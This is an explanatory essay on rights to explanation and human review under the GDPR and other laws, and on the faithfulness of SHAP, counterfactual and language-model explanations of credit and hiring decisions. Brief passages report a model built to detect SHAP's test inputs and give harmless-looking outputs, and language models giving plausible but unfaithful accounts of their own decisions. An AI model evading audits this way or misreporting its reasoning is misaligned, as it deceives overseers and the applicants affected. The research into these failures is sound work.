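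These notices help the applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment. She learns that late payment was a reason for the refusal, obtains her report, finds the false entry and disputes it. The bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete the entry if it proves wrong. The lender has a duty to give her reasons, and the bureau has a duty to keep her record accurate. But neither statute requires the lender to reopen the application, so she has to apply again to find out whether the correction makes a difference. If the lender had refused her by applying a poor model to an accurate record, a dispute with the bureau would not help her.

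Both countries show that a legislature can regulate transparency without regulating human oversight. The American notices can help people even when nobody has to review the decision. They work best for errors of fact, which the applicant can recognise and a third party can correct.

### Why legislators divide the duties

The usual reason for dividing the duties is that each should fall on the party able to perform it. Recital 93 of the AI Act says that risks can come from how a system is used as well as from its design, and that deployers are best placed to understand that use and the people it may affect. A software company cannot decide who works in a bank's credit department or how much time they have for each file, and the bank usually cannot inspect or retrain a model it has licensed.

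The European Parliament and Council applied the same reasoning to bias in the 2026 amendments. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The amendments extended this permission to deployers because deployers can also cause bias. For example, a bank that sets a different threshold in each region can create a disparity that the software company never sees.

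This is a good reason not to put every duty on one company, but what a company can do depends partly on what the law requires of it. A lender subject to Regulation B must give specific reasons even if its model cannot easily supply them, so it has a strong incentive not to buy such a model. If the duty applied only to lenders that already had the information, vendors would have less reason to provide it. The Italian court reasoned similarly when it refused to let a supplier's trade secrets limit what a ministry owed to teachers.

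The justification also does not explain why review is missing. The bank has the applicant's file, employs the staff and controls the loan, so it is the party best able to reconsider a refusal. The EU's Platform Work Directive puts the duty to review on the equivalent party, the platform. Article 86 of the AI Act, the Australian disclosure rules and the American notice rules all place a duty to inform on the organisation that makes the decision, but none requires it to consider the affected person's reply.

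## When a human in the process removes the right to an explanation

Suppose two banks use the same credit model, and each refuses an applicant who scores 0.87. At the first bank, software sends the refusal automatically. At the second, a credit officer opens the file, sees the score and signs the refusal. Under the GDPR, the first applicant can ask how the model reached its result, put her case to a person and contest the decision. The second may have none of these rights, even if the score was the main reason for the refusal.

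The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation and to human review only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's real involvement in the decision can remove both rights.

The condition is older than the GDPR. A 1978 French law prohibited administrative and private decisions that judged someone's conduct solely on an automated profile, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule. Legislators were worried about decisions made by machines alone, and a human decision-maker seemed the obvious remedy. But in 1992, while the directive was still a draft, the European Commission warned that people might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result.

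### How the GDPR links the two rights

An applicant's right to an explanation and a review depends on the following steps:

1. There must be a decision about her, such as the refusal of a loan.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate such things as a person's reliability or performance at work.
3. The decision must have legal effects on her or affect her to a similar degree. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
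4. Article 22 prohibits decisions that meet these conditions, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.
5. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.
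6. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask whether the organisation makes automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If it does, it must give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences for her, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* treated as a right to an explanation.

If the officer who signed really weighed the application, the answer at step 2 changes, because the decision did not rest solely on automated processing. The applicant then never reaches the steps that contain the review and the explanation.

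Her one remaining textual argument is that Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which suggests that organisations sometimes owe it in others. But the article does not specify which others, so a bank can refuse, and she would have to argue the point in court.

She also keeps the rights the GDPR gives everyone whose data an organisation holds. She can obtain a copy of her data and have errors corrected. The applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment could therefore find the false entry if she thought to ask. The bank would not have to tell her that the entry had lowered her score, or reconsider the loan after correcting the file. If the record is accurate and the model is at fault, the copy of her data will not help her much.

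A conscientious officer who telephoned her might help her more than either right would. But another officer might confirm sixty refusals an hour, and she cannot tell from the letter which kind she had. If the officer's involvement was nominal, the decision was effectively automated and she is entitled to an explanation. To show this, she needs to know how the officer worked, and the bank may refuse to tell her on the ground that a person made the decision.

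European data protection authorities anticipated part of this problem in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by pretending that a human was involved. The oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also tell organisations to record, in their assessment of the risks to personal data, how far and at what stage people take part in the decision. Such a record would settle many disputes, but the GDPR does not generally entitle the applicant to see it.

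### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union changed when human involvement removes the right to an explanation, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

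If SCHUFA had been right, she could not have demanded an explanation from it, because only the bank would have made a decision. But a bank usually does not know how the agency calculates its scores, so even if the decision had been fully automated, the bank could not have told her what she wanted to know.

The Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will pay and another company "draws strongly" on that figure to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

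After this judgment, applicants keep their rights against the credit agency even when a bank employee signs the refusal. The Court considered how much the score influenced the refusal, not whether a person was involved in between. This approach fits how lending works far better than the older reading, under which almost any signature could separate the score from the refusal.

"Draws strongly" is a vague standard. A bank that refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores probably meets it, but one that refuses 70 per cent after looking at income and existing debts might not. The evidence is in the bank's records, which neither the applicant nor the agency controls. A bank that wanted to help the agency could also tell its officers to record another reason for each refusal, even if that reason made no difference.

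The judgment is also less clear about a bank that builds its own model. Much of the Court's reasoning depended on one company having the information and another making the final decision. A bank that scores applicants itself has the information and makes the decision, so no information is out of reach. An applicant can argue that the score is equally decisive whoever calculates it. The bank can answer that the Court described a score passed to a third party, and that the only decision the bank has made is its officer's.

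### Symbolic involvement at Uber and Ola

In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to no longer count as automated. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged them for fraud. Uber said employees on a specialist risk team had investigated the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

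The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. They worked at a distance, in an office in Kraków, and Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts without first giving them a hearing. Uber had also said too little about what its employees were qualified to judge. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and Uber had to explain them.

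The court's approach to proof helps with the circular problem that the loan applicant faces. The drivers had no way of knowing what Uber's employees in Kraków did. Once the drivers had given grounds for thinking that software had made the decision, the court expected Uber to describe what those employees had contributed, which should be easy for an employer whose reviewers do real work.

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the same rules to automated profiles, including fraud probability scores, that influenced the work drivers received. Such profiles can reduce a driver's income even if the driver is never dismissed.

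The Uber drivers won their case but did not get an explanation straight away. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties over two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority decided a simpler case in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. It handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, but the case began in France. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority received a collective complaint in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers.

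Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or were flagged for fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. According to CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It held that they affected drivers significantly because a driver without an account cannot earn anything through Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber told drivers too little about its automated decisions. Uber thus breached both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the duty to inform. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

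Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine is almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

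The company also points out that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. That would not by itself answer the charge, because under Article 22, review after the event is a safeguard that an organisation must offer when it is allowed to automate a decision. Such a review does not make the software's original decision a human one, and a driver whose account is later restored has still lost income during the suspension.

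The fine gives less guidance than its size suggests on how much human involvement is enough, because the Dutch authority found that nobody had taken part and so did not need to judge the quality of anyone's work. The Amsterdam court's 2023 decision is a better guide for companies that employ reviewers. There is also a risk that other companies will respond to the fine merely by having a person approve automated decisions. If that person does little more than press a button, drivers will be no better protected and will find it harder to prove that they are entitled to an explanation.

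The money does not go to the drivers either. Reuters reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Presuming that the machine decided

The EDPS proposed a more general answer in its 2025 paper on human oversight. Where operators rely heavily on a system's output, regulators could presume that the decision is automated, even if a person formally makes it. The EDPS does not supervise private companies and its suggestion is not binding, but it addresses the question of how to prove that a decision is automated.

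Under a presumption, the bank would have to show what its officer contributed. The applicant would need only some evidence of heavy reliance on the score, for example that officers follow it in 99 cases out of 100. If the bank could not show that the officers had examined the files, the applicant would get an explanation and a review.

However, agreement alone is weak evidence. A good reviewer of an accurate model should agree with it nearly all the time, and a rule that punished agreement would encourage officers to reverse a few sound decisions for show. Other records would be more informative: how long officers spend on a file, whether they open anything besides the score, how often they ask applicants for documents, and whether the decisions they reverse turn out to have been wrong. The bank can easily produce all of these, which is a good reason to require them. Since the bank could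 rebut the presumption, a careful department would not lose its status as a human decision-maker because its model was accurate.

### The trigger in five laws

Some laws grant the right to an explanation only when no person was involved in the decision, while under Colorado's SB 26-189 the right depends on how much the system affected the result.

| Law | What triggers the rights | What a person must know and do for involvement to count |
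|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The article sets no test. Regulators' guidelines require authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The Act does not spell this out, but it requires attention to how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can add detail by regulation |
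| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | A decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | The statute sets no test |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision |
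| Colorado SB 26-189 | A system that materially influences the decision | Human involvement does not by itself end the rights |

The British law lets organisations automate decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does. They can rely on their legitimate interests, whereas EU law requires a contract, a legal authorisation or consent. In return, as Mills & Reeve explain, they must tell people about automated decisions and offer a way to contest them that includes human review. The firm warns that Uber's treatment of its drivers might also have been unlawful in Britain. Parliament wrote "meaningful" into the statute, so organisations cannot argue that any signature is enough. Regulators, courts and ministers have the harder task of deciding what counts as a meaningful contribution.

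Quebec gives people unusually good rights when a decision is based exclusively on automated processing, even if the decision is a minor one. A company must tell the person that the decision was automated, no later than when it tells her the result. If she asks, it must give her the personal information it used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. She can then submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review it. But a finance company in Montreal that has an employee take a real part in each refusal has none of these duties under this provision, so the more it would have to explain, the more reason it has to involve an employee.

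California has the most precise test of human involvement. Job applicants screened by an employer's software have rights to notice, to information about how the software reached its output and, with exceptions, to opt out. An employer can avoid these duties by involving a recruiter, but only if she can interpret the software's score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the power to decide differently. The regulation accepts part of the argument that overseers need to understand the machine, but the applicant benefits only through the recruiter. If the recruiter meets the test, the employer no longer has to tell the applicant about the software under these rules, even though a well-informed recruiter could explain the result to the applicant.

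The Californian rules also allow a human role after the decision. A business can often refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the result. The appeal replaces only the opt-out, so the applicant keeps her right to information. This is more sensible than letting a reviewer at an earlier stage remove both rights, because an applicant who appeals needs the information to say what went wrong. Many bank loans fall outside the regulations, since California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial law covers.

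Colorado's test removes most of the advantage of adding a person to the process. If a credit score of 0.87 materially influenced the refusal, the test is met even if an officer thought hard before signing the letter. Article 86 of the AI Act likewise covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a system's output.

A test of influence is hard to apply because someone must decide when influence is material, and companies will say that the score was one factor among many. The natural check is to ask whether the result would have been different without the score. This may be impossible to know for a single application, but a company could have officers decide a sample of files without seeing the scores and compare the results. A test of influence also covers more decisions, including some that depended mostly on the officer's own judgment. Those are harder to explain, because the bank has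 to say what the model contributed, what the officer added and why the two together led to a refusal.

### Reasons that human deciders already owe

The trigger has a respectable defence. Article 22 addresses the particular danger that nobody considers the person's case. When someone does consider it, the ordinary law on human decisions applies, with its own duties to give reasons and its own appeals. On this view, the officer's applicant is still protected, but by the law on lending, employment or public administration, which suits her case better than data protection law.

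Public bodies must often explain a decision even when a human makes it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. German administrative law requires an authority that decides in writing to state the main facts and legal grounds, which the person affected can challenge in court. When a welfare officer refuses a claim in this way, the claimant learns the grounds and can dispute them, whether or not software was involved.

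German law also shows where the defence can fail. An authority may omit reasons when it issues many similar decisions or uses automatic equipment to issue decisions, provided the circumstances of the case do not require reasons. If an official approves a batch of decisions prepared by software, the authority may argue that his involvement means they were not solely automated, and also claim the exemption from giving reasons because it used automatic equipment. A court would probably expect reasons when an authority refuses an important benefit, but both exceptions could still apply in smaller cases.

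An official's reasons may also leave out the algorithm's role. He can truthfully write that the claimant's circumstances called for further checks without mentioning that she was selected because of a risk score. French law requires public bodies to tell people when an individual decision rests on algorithmic processing and, on request, to explain how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and how its parameters applied to them. These duties apply even when an official is involved. A legislature can therefore require public bodies to explain both the human and the automated parts of a decision.

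The defence is much weaker for private companies, because many of them have no duty to give reasons. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a woman whom a German company twice declined to interview, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a rejected applicant has no right under EU equality law to learn whether the employer hired someone else. A complete refusal to give information can count as evidence of discrimination, but that helps only an applicant who is already prepared to sue. When a recruiter decides by following a hiring score, the applicant may therefore lose her right to an explanation under the GDPR without gaining one under employment law. Self-employed drivers are in a similar position if the law on dismissal does not cover them.

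Credit is an exception, which helps the defenders. American lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal, whoever made it. In the EU, a new consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026. Under it, whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The officer's signature does not remove these rights, so the applicant at the start of this section would no longer depend on Article 22 for a consumer loan within the directive's scope.

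That directive supports the defence only in part. Other law did fill the gap, but only after the EU legislature wrote a new rule, with a trigger that omits the word "solely". Small traders on online marketplaces have comparable protection under a 2019 regulation, which requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend a business and most platforms to handle its complaints. This protection may be temporary, because a negotiating draft described in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) would end those provisions after 2032, as part of a wider effort to remove rules that newer legislation overlaps. The argument that people can rely on other law therefore has to be rechecked whenever that law changes.

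So the defence works where a separate duty to give reasons covers the software's part in the decision. A job applicant or a self-employed driver may not be owed such a duty, and a human's involvement can then leave them entitled to less explanation than they would get for a fully automated decision.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use. For example, a bank could have treated automating a loan decision as "necessary" for the contract even if an employee could have made the decision.

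The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate legislation, at first dropped the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026, the Council's presidency put part of the change back in a second draft. According to the Council, this draft leaves the prohibition and its three exceptions unchanged, but a recital states that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft of the same recital repeats that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

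The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, and notes that talks can start only once the European Parliament has adopted its position. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the heads of government had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026.

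Critics are right that the change would let companies automate more decisions, but it could also help some applicants. A bank that is unsure whether it may lawfully automate refusals has a reason to add an officer, however little he does. If the contract exception clearly covered its lending, the bank could drop the officer, and it would then have to give every refused applicant an explanation and a human review on request. But a bank that preferred not to explain its model could keep him, because both the Commission's proposal and the Council's April draft leave the word "solely" in place.

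## Whether explanations show what the machine actually did

A bank can give every refused applicant a letter of sensible reasons that had no effect on the model's score. This is a problem for all three positions on oversight and transparency. A reviewer who relies on an unfaithful explanation will look for the error in the wrong place, and an applicant who contests the refusal will rebut a reason that played no part in it. The problem is smaller for those who would govern oversight and transparency separately, because they trust test results more than explanations. But a model can pass every test on past cases without anyone knowing which rule it follows.

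### Three rules with identical results

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on two inputs. A is the share of payments an applicant made on time in the bank's own records, and B is the same share in a credit bureau's file. In the bank's past data, A and B are always equal. An applicant needs a score of at least 0.60, and the model could have learned any of three rules.

| Rule | Score if A = 0.5 and B = 0.5 | Accurate reason for that refusal | Score if A = 1 and B = 0.25 |
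|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8A | 0.40, refused | Late payments in the bank's records | 0.80, approved |
| 0.8B | 0.40, refused | Late payments in the bureau's file | 0.20, refused |
| 0.4A + 0.4B | 0.40, refused | Late payments in both | 0.50, refused |

The three rules give the same score for everyone in the past data, so they are equally accurate, and comparing past scores with past repayments cannot show which one the bank is using. But the statement "your bureau file lowered your score" is false under the first rule, true under the second, and only part of the explanation under the third.

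The last column shows an applicant who has always paid on time but whose bureau file wrongly lists missed payments. The first rule approves her and the other two refuse her. A vague reason such as "your payment history" would fit all three rules, but she could not learn from it which record to correct. To find out which rule the model uses, someone has to read the rule or test the model on cases where A and B differ.

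### Models that people can read

A short formula or a small decision tree is as easy to follow as a points table. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* says that with a tree, the bank can trace the path from an applicant's income and credit history to the result and explain that path to her.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. Its example of a readable model predicts a house price as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the draft names three properties that make a model readable: the output changes in proportion to the input, it always changes in the same direction, and few factors interact. Models with hundreds of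 rules or very large decision trees lose this readability, even though each step is simple.

If a model is simple enough to read, its formula is a faithful explanation of what it did. If the formula is 0.8B, where B is the input from the bureau's file, the result depended only on that file. The formula does not show that the file is correct, or why training produced a model that uses B when another input, A, would have worked as well.

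The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others have argued that high-stakes decisions should use readable models for this reason. Lenders that use them give up some accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that combinations of many decision trees now dominate credit benchmarks, and that their lead over simpler methods is large enough that institutions are unwilling to abandon them. Lenders explain these combinations using techniques that work from outside the model.

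### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a result. The most popular method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Imagine revealing an applicant's inputs to the model one at a time. Each new input moves the expected score up or down. The Shapley value of an input is the average movement it causes over all the possible orders of revealing them:

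Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include j. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other people. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the second is the change in the average score when j is then revealed. The applicant's score always equals the average score plus the sum of the Shapley values.

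Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose the average customer has A = B = 0.9 and so scores 0.72. An applicant with A = B = 0.5 scores 0.40, so the drop to explain is 0.32. If the rule is 0.8A, revealing A lowers the score by 0.32 in either order and revealing B changes nothing, so Φ_A = −0.32 and Φ_B = 0. If the rule is 0.8B, the values swap. For the mixed rule, each input gets −0.16.

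SHAP distinguishes the three rules only because it fills in the hidden input with other people's values. This produces combinations that no real customer had, such as A = 0.5 with B = 0.9. Another version of the method avoids this by using only values that occur together in the data. In that version, knowing that A is 0.5 also reveals that B is 0.5, so whichever input comes first accounts for the whole drop. Each input gets −0.16 under all three rules, even the one that ignores B. Both versions are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, and a letter with the statement "B contributed −0.16" does not show which version the bank used.

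Explanations of real models can also mislead because the models' inputs interact. Günther and colleagues show this in a model that predicts heart disease. When they raise one patient's age and keep everything else fixed, his predicted risk falls. Yet a plot of the Shapley values for age among similar patients rises with age, so a doctor would naturally expect his predicted risk to rise too. Changing his age can also change the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot for age leaves out.

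They show that the natural reading is exactly right only for additive models, in which each input has its own separate effect on the score. All three rules in the bank example are additive, but the models that lenders most want to explain often are not. A dishonest provider can also exploit the fact that SHAP tests a model on artificial combinations of inputs, by building a model that detects these combinations and gives harmless-looking outputs for them.

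### The smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to find a counterfactual explanation, the nearest case in which the applicant would have succeeded, by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x stands for the applicant's actual inputs, x′ for an altered set, f(x′) for the model's score on the altered set, and y′ for the score she needs. The first term penalises altered inputs that miss the needed score, and the second penalises distance from her real ones. Increasing λ gives the first term more weight until the answer is close enough to y′. To measure distance, they suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, so that €1,000 of income does not automatically outweigh ten years of age.

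The applicant with A = B = 0.5 needs a score of 0.60. Under the rule 0.8A, the nearest successful case has A = 0.75 and the same B. Under 0.8B, it has B = 0.75 and the same A. Under the mixed rule, she needs 0.5 more in total across the two inputs. Adding 0.25 to each input or 0.5 to either one gives equally near successful cases, so the bank can truthfully mention its own records, the bureau's file or both.

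Counterfactuals have a great advantage over other explanations of opaque models because anyone who can run the model can check them. A counterfactual is true if the altered inputs produce an approval. Counterfactuals can also reveal things that a lender would not volunteer. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man whom a lender automatically refused a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This was no use as advice on what to change, but it gave him strong grounds for a complaint.

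A true statement about a model may reveal very little about how the model behaves. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is stable if it still works when the suggested values vary somewhat, or if the same change also works for similar applicants. It gives reliable information about the model's behaviour nearby if and only if it is stable in at least one of these senses. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual cannot tell whether it is stable.

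### Looking inside the network

Attributions and counterfactuals treat the model as a black box, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the learned states between input and output. One technique is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from those states, such as whether a customer has missed a payment. If the probe succeeds, the network has encoded the fact, but it may not have used it. In the bank example, a probe trained on past data could not even tell whether the network had encoded A or B, because the two never differ in that data. To test whether the network uses what it encodes, researchers also alter an internal state and see whether the output changes.

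*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes real progress. By the middle of 2024, for instance, researchers could use sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's states down into separate concepts, on models with billions of parameters. But the paper also describes an "interpretability gap", in which models have gained abilities faster than anyone has learned to explain them. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The problems they list include concepts that change when researchers repeat the analysis from a different random start, and false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding.

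This research concerns the safety of advanced AI, not credit. A bank's network is smaller and has a narrower task, so the problem may be easier there. But to tell a customer why it refused her, a lender would need to explain that one decision in words she could use, and a list of the network's internal concepts is not yet such an explanation.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Lenders and agencies have begun to consider using language models as a much cheaper source of explanations. How faithful those explanations can be depends on what the model is used for.

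In the more cautious arrangement, a conventional model scores the applicant, SHAP lists how much each input contributed to the score, and a language model turns the list into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes this from asking the language model to work out which inputs mattered. A bank can check the prose by comparing each sentence with the list, and it should, because, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns, a fluent reason with no basis in the list may persuade readers more than the correct one. Prose that matches the list will still repeat any errors in SHAP's attributions.

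The problem is harder when the language model also makes the decision. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models from 2024 on loans made through the American platform LendingClub. For each loan, a model was given 21 facts, such as income, debts and the purpose of the loan, and produced an estimate of the probability of repayment with a short explanation. The researchers separately asked the models whether each kind of fact would count for or against an applicant, or not at all. They then calculated Shapley values for a sample of 250 loans, which required running a model about 440 times per loan on altered inputs. The models' accounts of what mattered often did not match the Shapley values.

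This is a good reason not to trust such accounts unchecked, but it does not prove that each mismatch was a false explanation. Whether income generally helps is a different question from what income did in one case. The Shapley values were also rough, since they came from only four random orders per loan. Some of the inputs overlap, as A and B do. A loan's sub-grade, for example, determines its grade, so the method has to divide the effect between two versions of one fact. Newer and larger models may explain their decisions more accurately, but better predictions alone would not show that, because all three of the bank's rules predict equally well.

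*Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by testing particular answers. It identifies the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions them. An employer could test a hiring model in a similar way by changing only the candidate's age in an application. If the recommendation changes but the stated reasons never mention age, the explanation has omitted a factor that affected the recommendation. In tests on three language models and two sets of questions, some explanations were plausible but unfaithful. Developers of advanced models also report limits on what a model's written reasoning reveals about its decisions.

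Readers' opinions of an explanation are no substitute for such a test. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model trained to decide mortgage applications and explain the results. Its predictions came close to those of strong conventional models. Professional underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untrained version, and rated them higher for clarity, relevance to risk and trust. These qualities are useful in a letter, but an underwriter would have liked an explanation citing "late payments in the bureau's file" just as well if the model had actually used the bank's own records.

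### A true reason that leaves a family refused

An explanation can be faithful and still fail the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either alone disqualifies it. A language model given the rules correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family spends the money and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

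To measure how often this happens, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact decision for any combination of facts. Three cover American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. Twenty language models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. The models did not make the decisions. For each explanation, the program checked whether any change to the facts cited in the explanation could reverse the refusal while the person's request stayed the same.

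Failures can be predicted by simple logic before a model writes an explanation. If two reasons for a refusal share no fact, correcting one leaves the other in force, so an explanation has to mention a fact from each. Under the three benefit programmes, most possible refusals had at least two reasons, and in 95 per cent or more of those, no single correct reason was enough. These figures count combinations of facts, not real applicants, who may have simpler cases.

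Among the explanations of refusals with several reasons, 17,859 stated at least one reason correctly and completely. For 37 per cent of these, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. For one small model, the figure was 79 per cent. The usual correctness checks did no better than chance at finding these failures, because nothing in the explanations was false.

Capable models made the mistake much less often. When a refusal had several reasons, the commercial models cited enough facts in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. Four open models scored between 40 and 77 per cent without time to reason before answering, and between 89 and 99 per cent with it. The problem returned in complicated cases. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine sets of results from commercial or reasoning models fell below 80 per cent. Asking for every rule that caused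 the refusal raised the scores of every open model that had room to improve. The measure is lenient, because it counts an explanation as sufficient if some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the explanation doesn't say what that change is.

Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know all the independent reasons for it. If the family proves that the agency overvalued its savings, it still won't get the housing if another reason for refusal applies. For rules like these, the program that makes the decision can also list every reason. Arunkumar therefore recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. A language model could then improve the wording without choosing the reasons.

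### Whether opaque models can meet the legal duty

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has drafted guidelines on explaining decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft requires two kinds of explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). A general explanation, usually given before the decision, covers the types of data and their overall weight. A specific explanation, given on request, covers the data that counted in the person's own case, how much each factor weighed, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. No such list of factors and weights exists for a large neural network, and the AP doubts that organisations can lawfully let such a network decide alone.

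The draft discusses attributions and counterfactuals for explaining models that are hard to read, but warns that organisations may have to supplement them. It cites a study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected. The AP sees no technique that is good enough for the most opaque models. It therefore wants organisations to work out whether they can explain a model's decisions before using it.

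A language model's own explanation is not enough to show what it actually did either. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 makes 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The same is true of a model that refuses a loan and then writes a sensible paragraph about debt.

The AP took comments on the draft until 26 May 2026 and presented the draft's main points at a conference workshop that month. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the workshop notice, says the AP would publish the guidance later in the year.

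Lawyers who advise companies read the duty less strictly. An article on Mondaq calls the draft one of the strictest positions so far and takes it to mean that using an opaque language model lawfully for these decisions may be practically impossible. But it argues that the law generally does not require source code, weights or a perfect reconstruction of every step. A company that cannot fully explain a result can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it tested the model, and what human review is available.

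*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports their position on reconstruction. But most of the items on their list would be the same for every applicant. The model's version number, for example, would not tell a woman that her credit bureau file contains a false entry. The same judgment requires a company to be able to say something true about her particular case.

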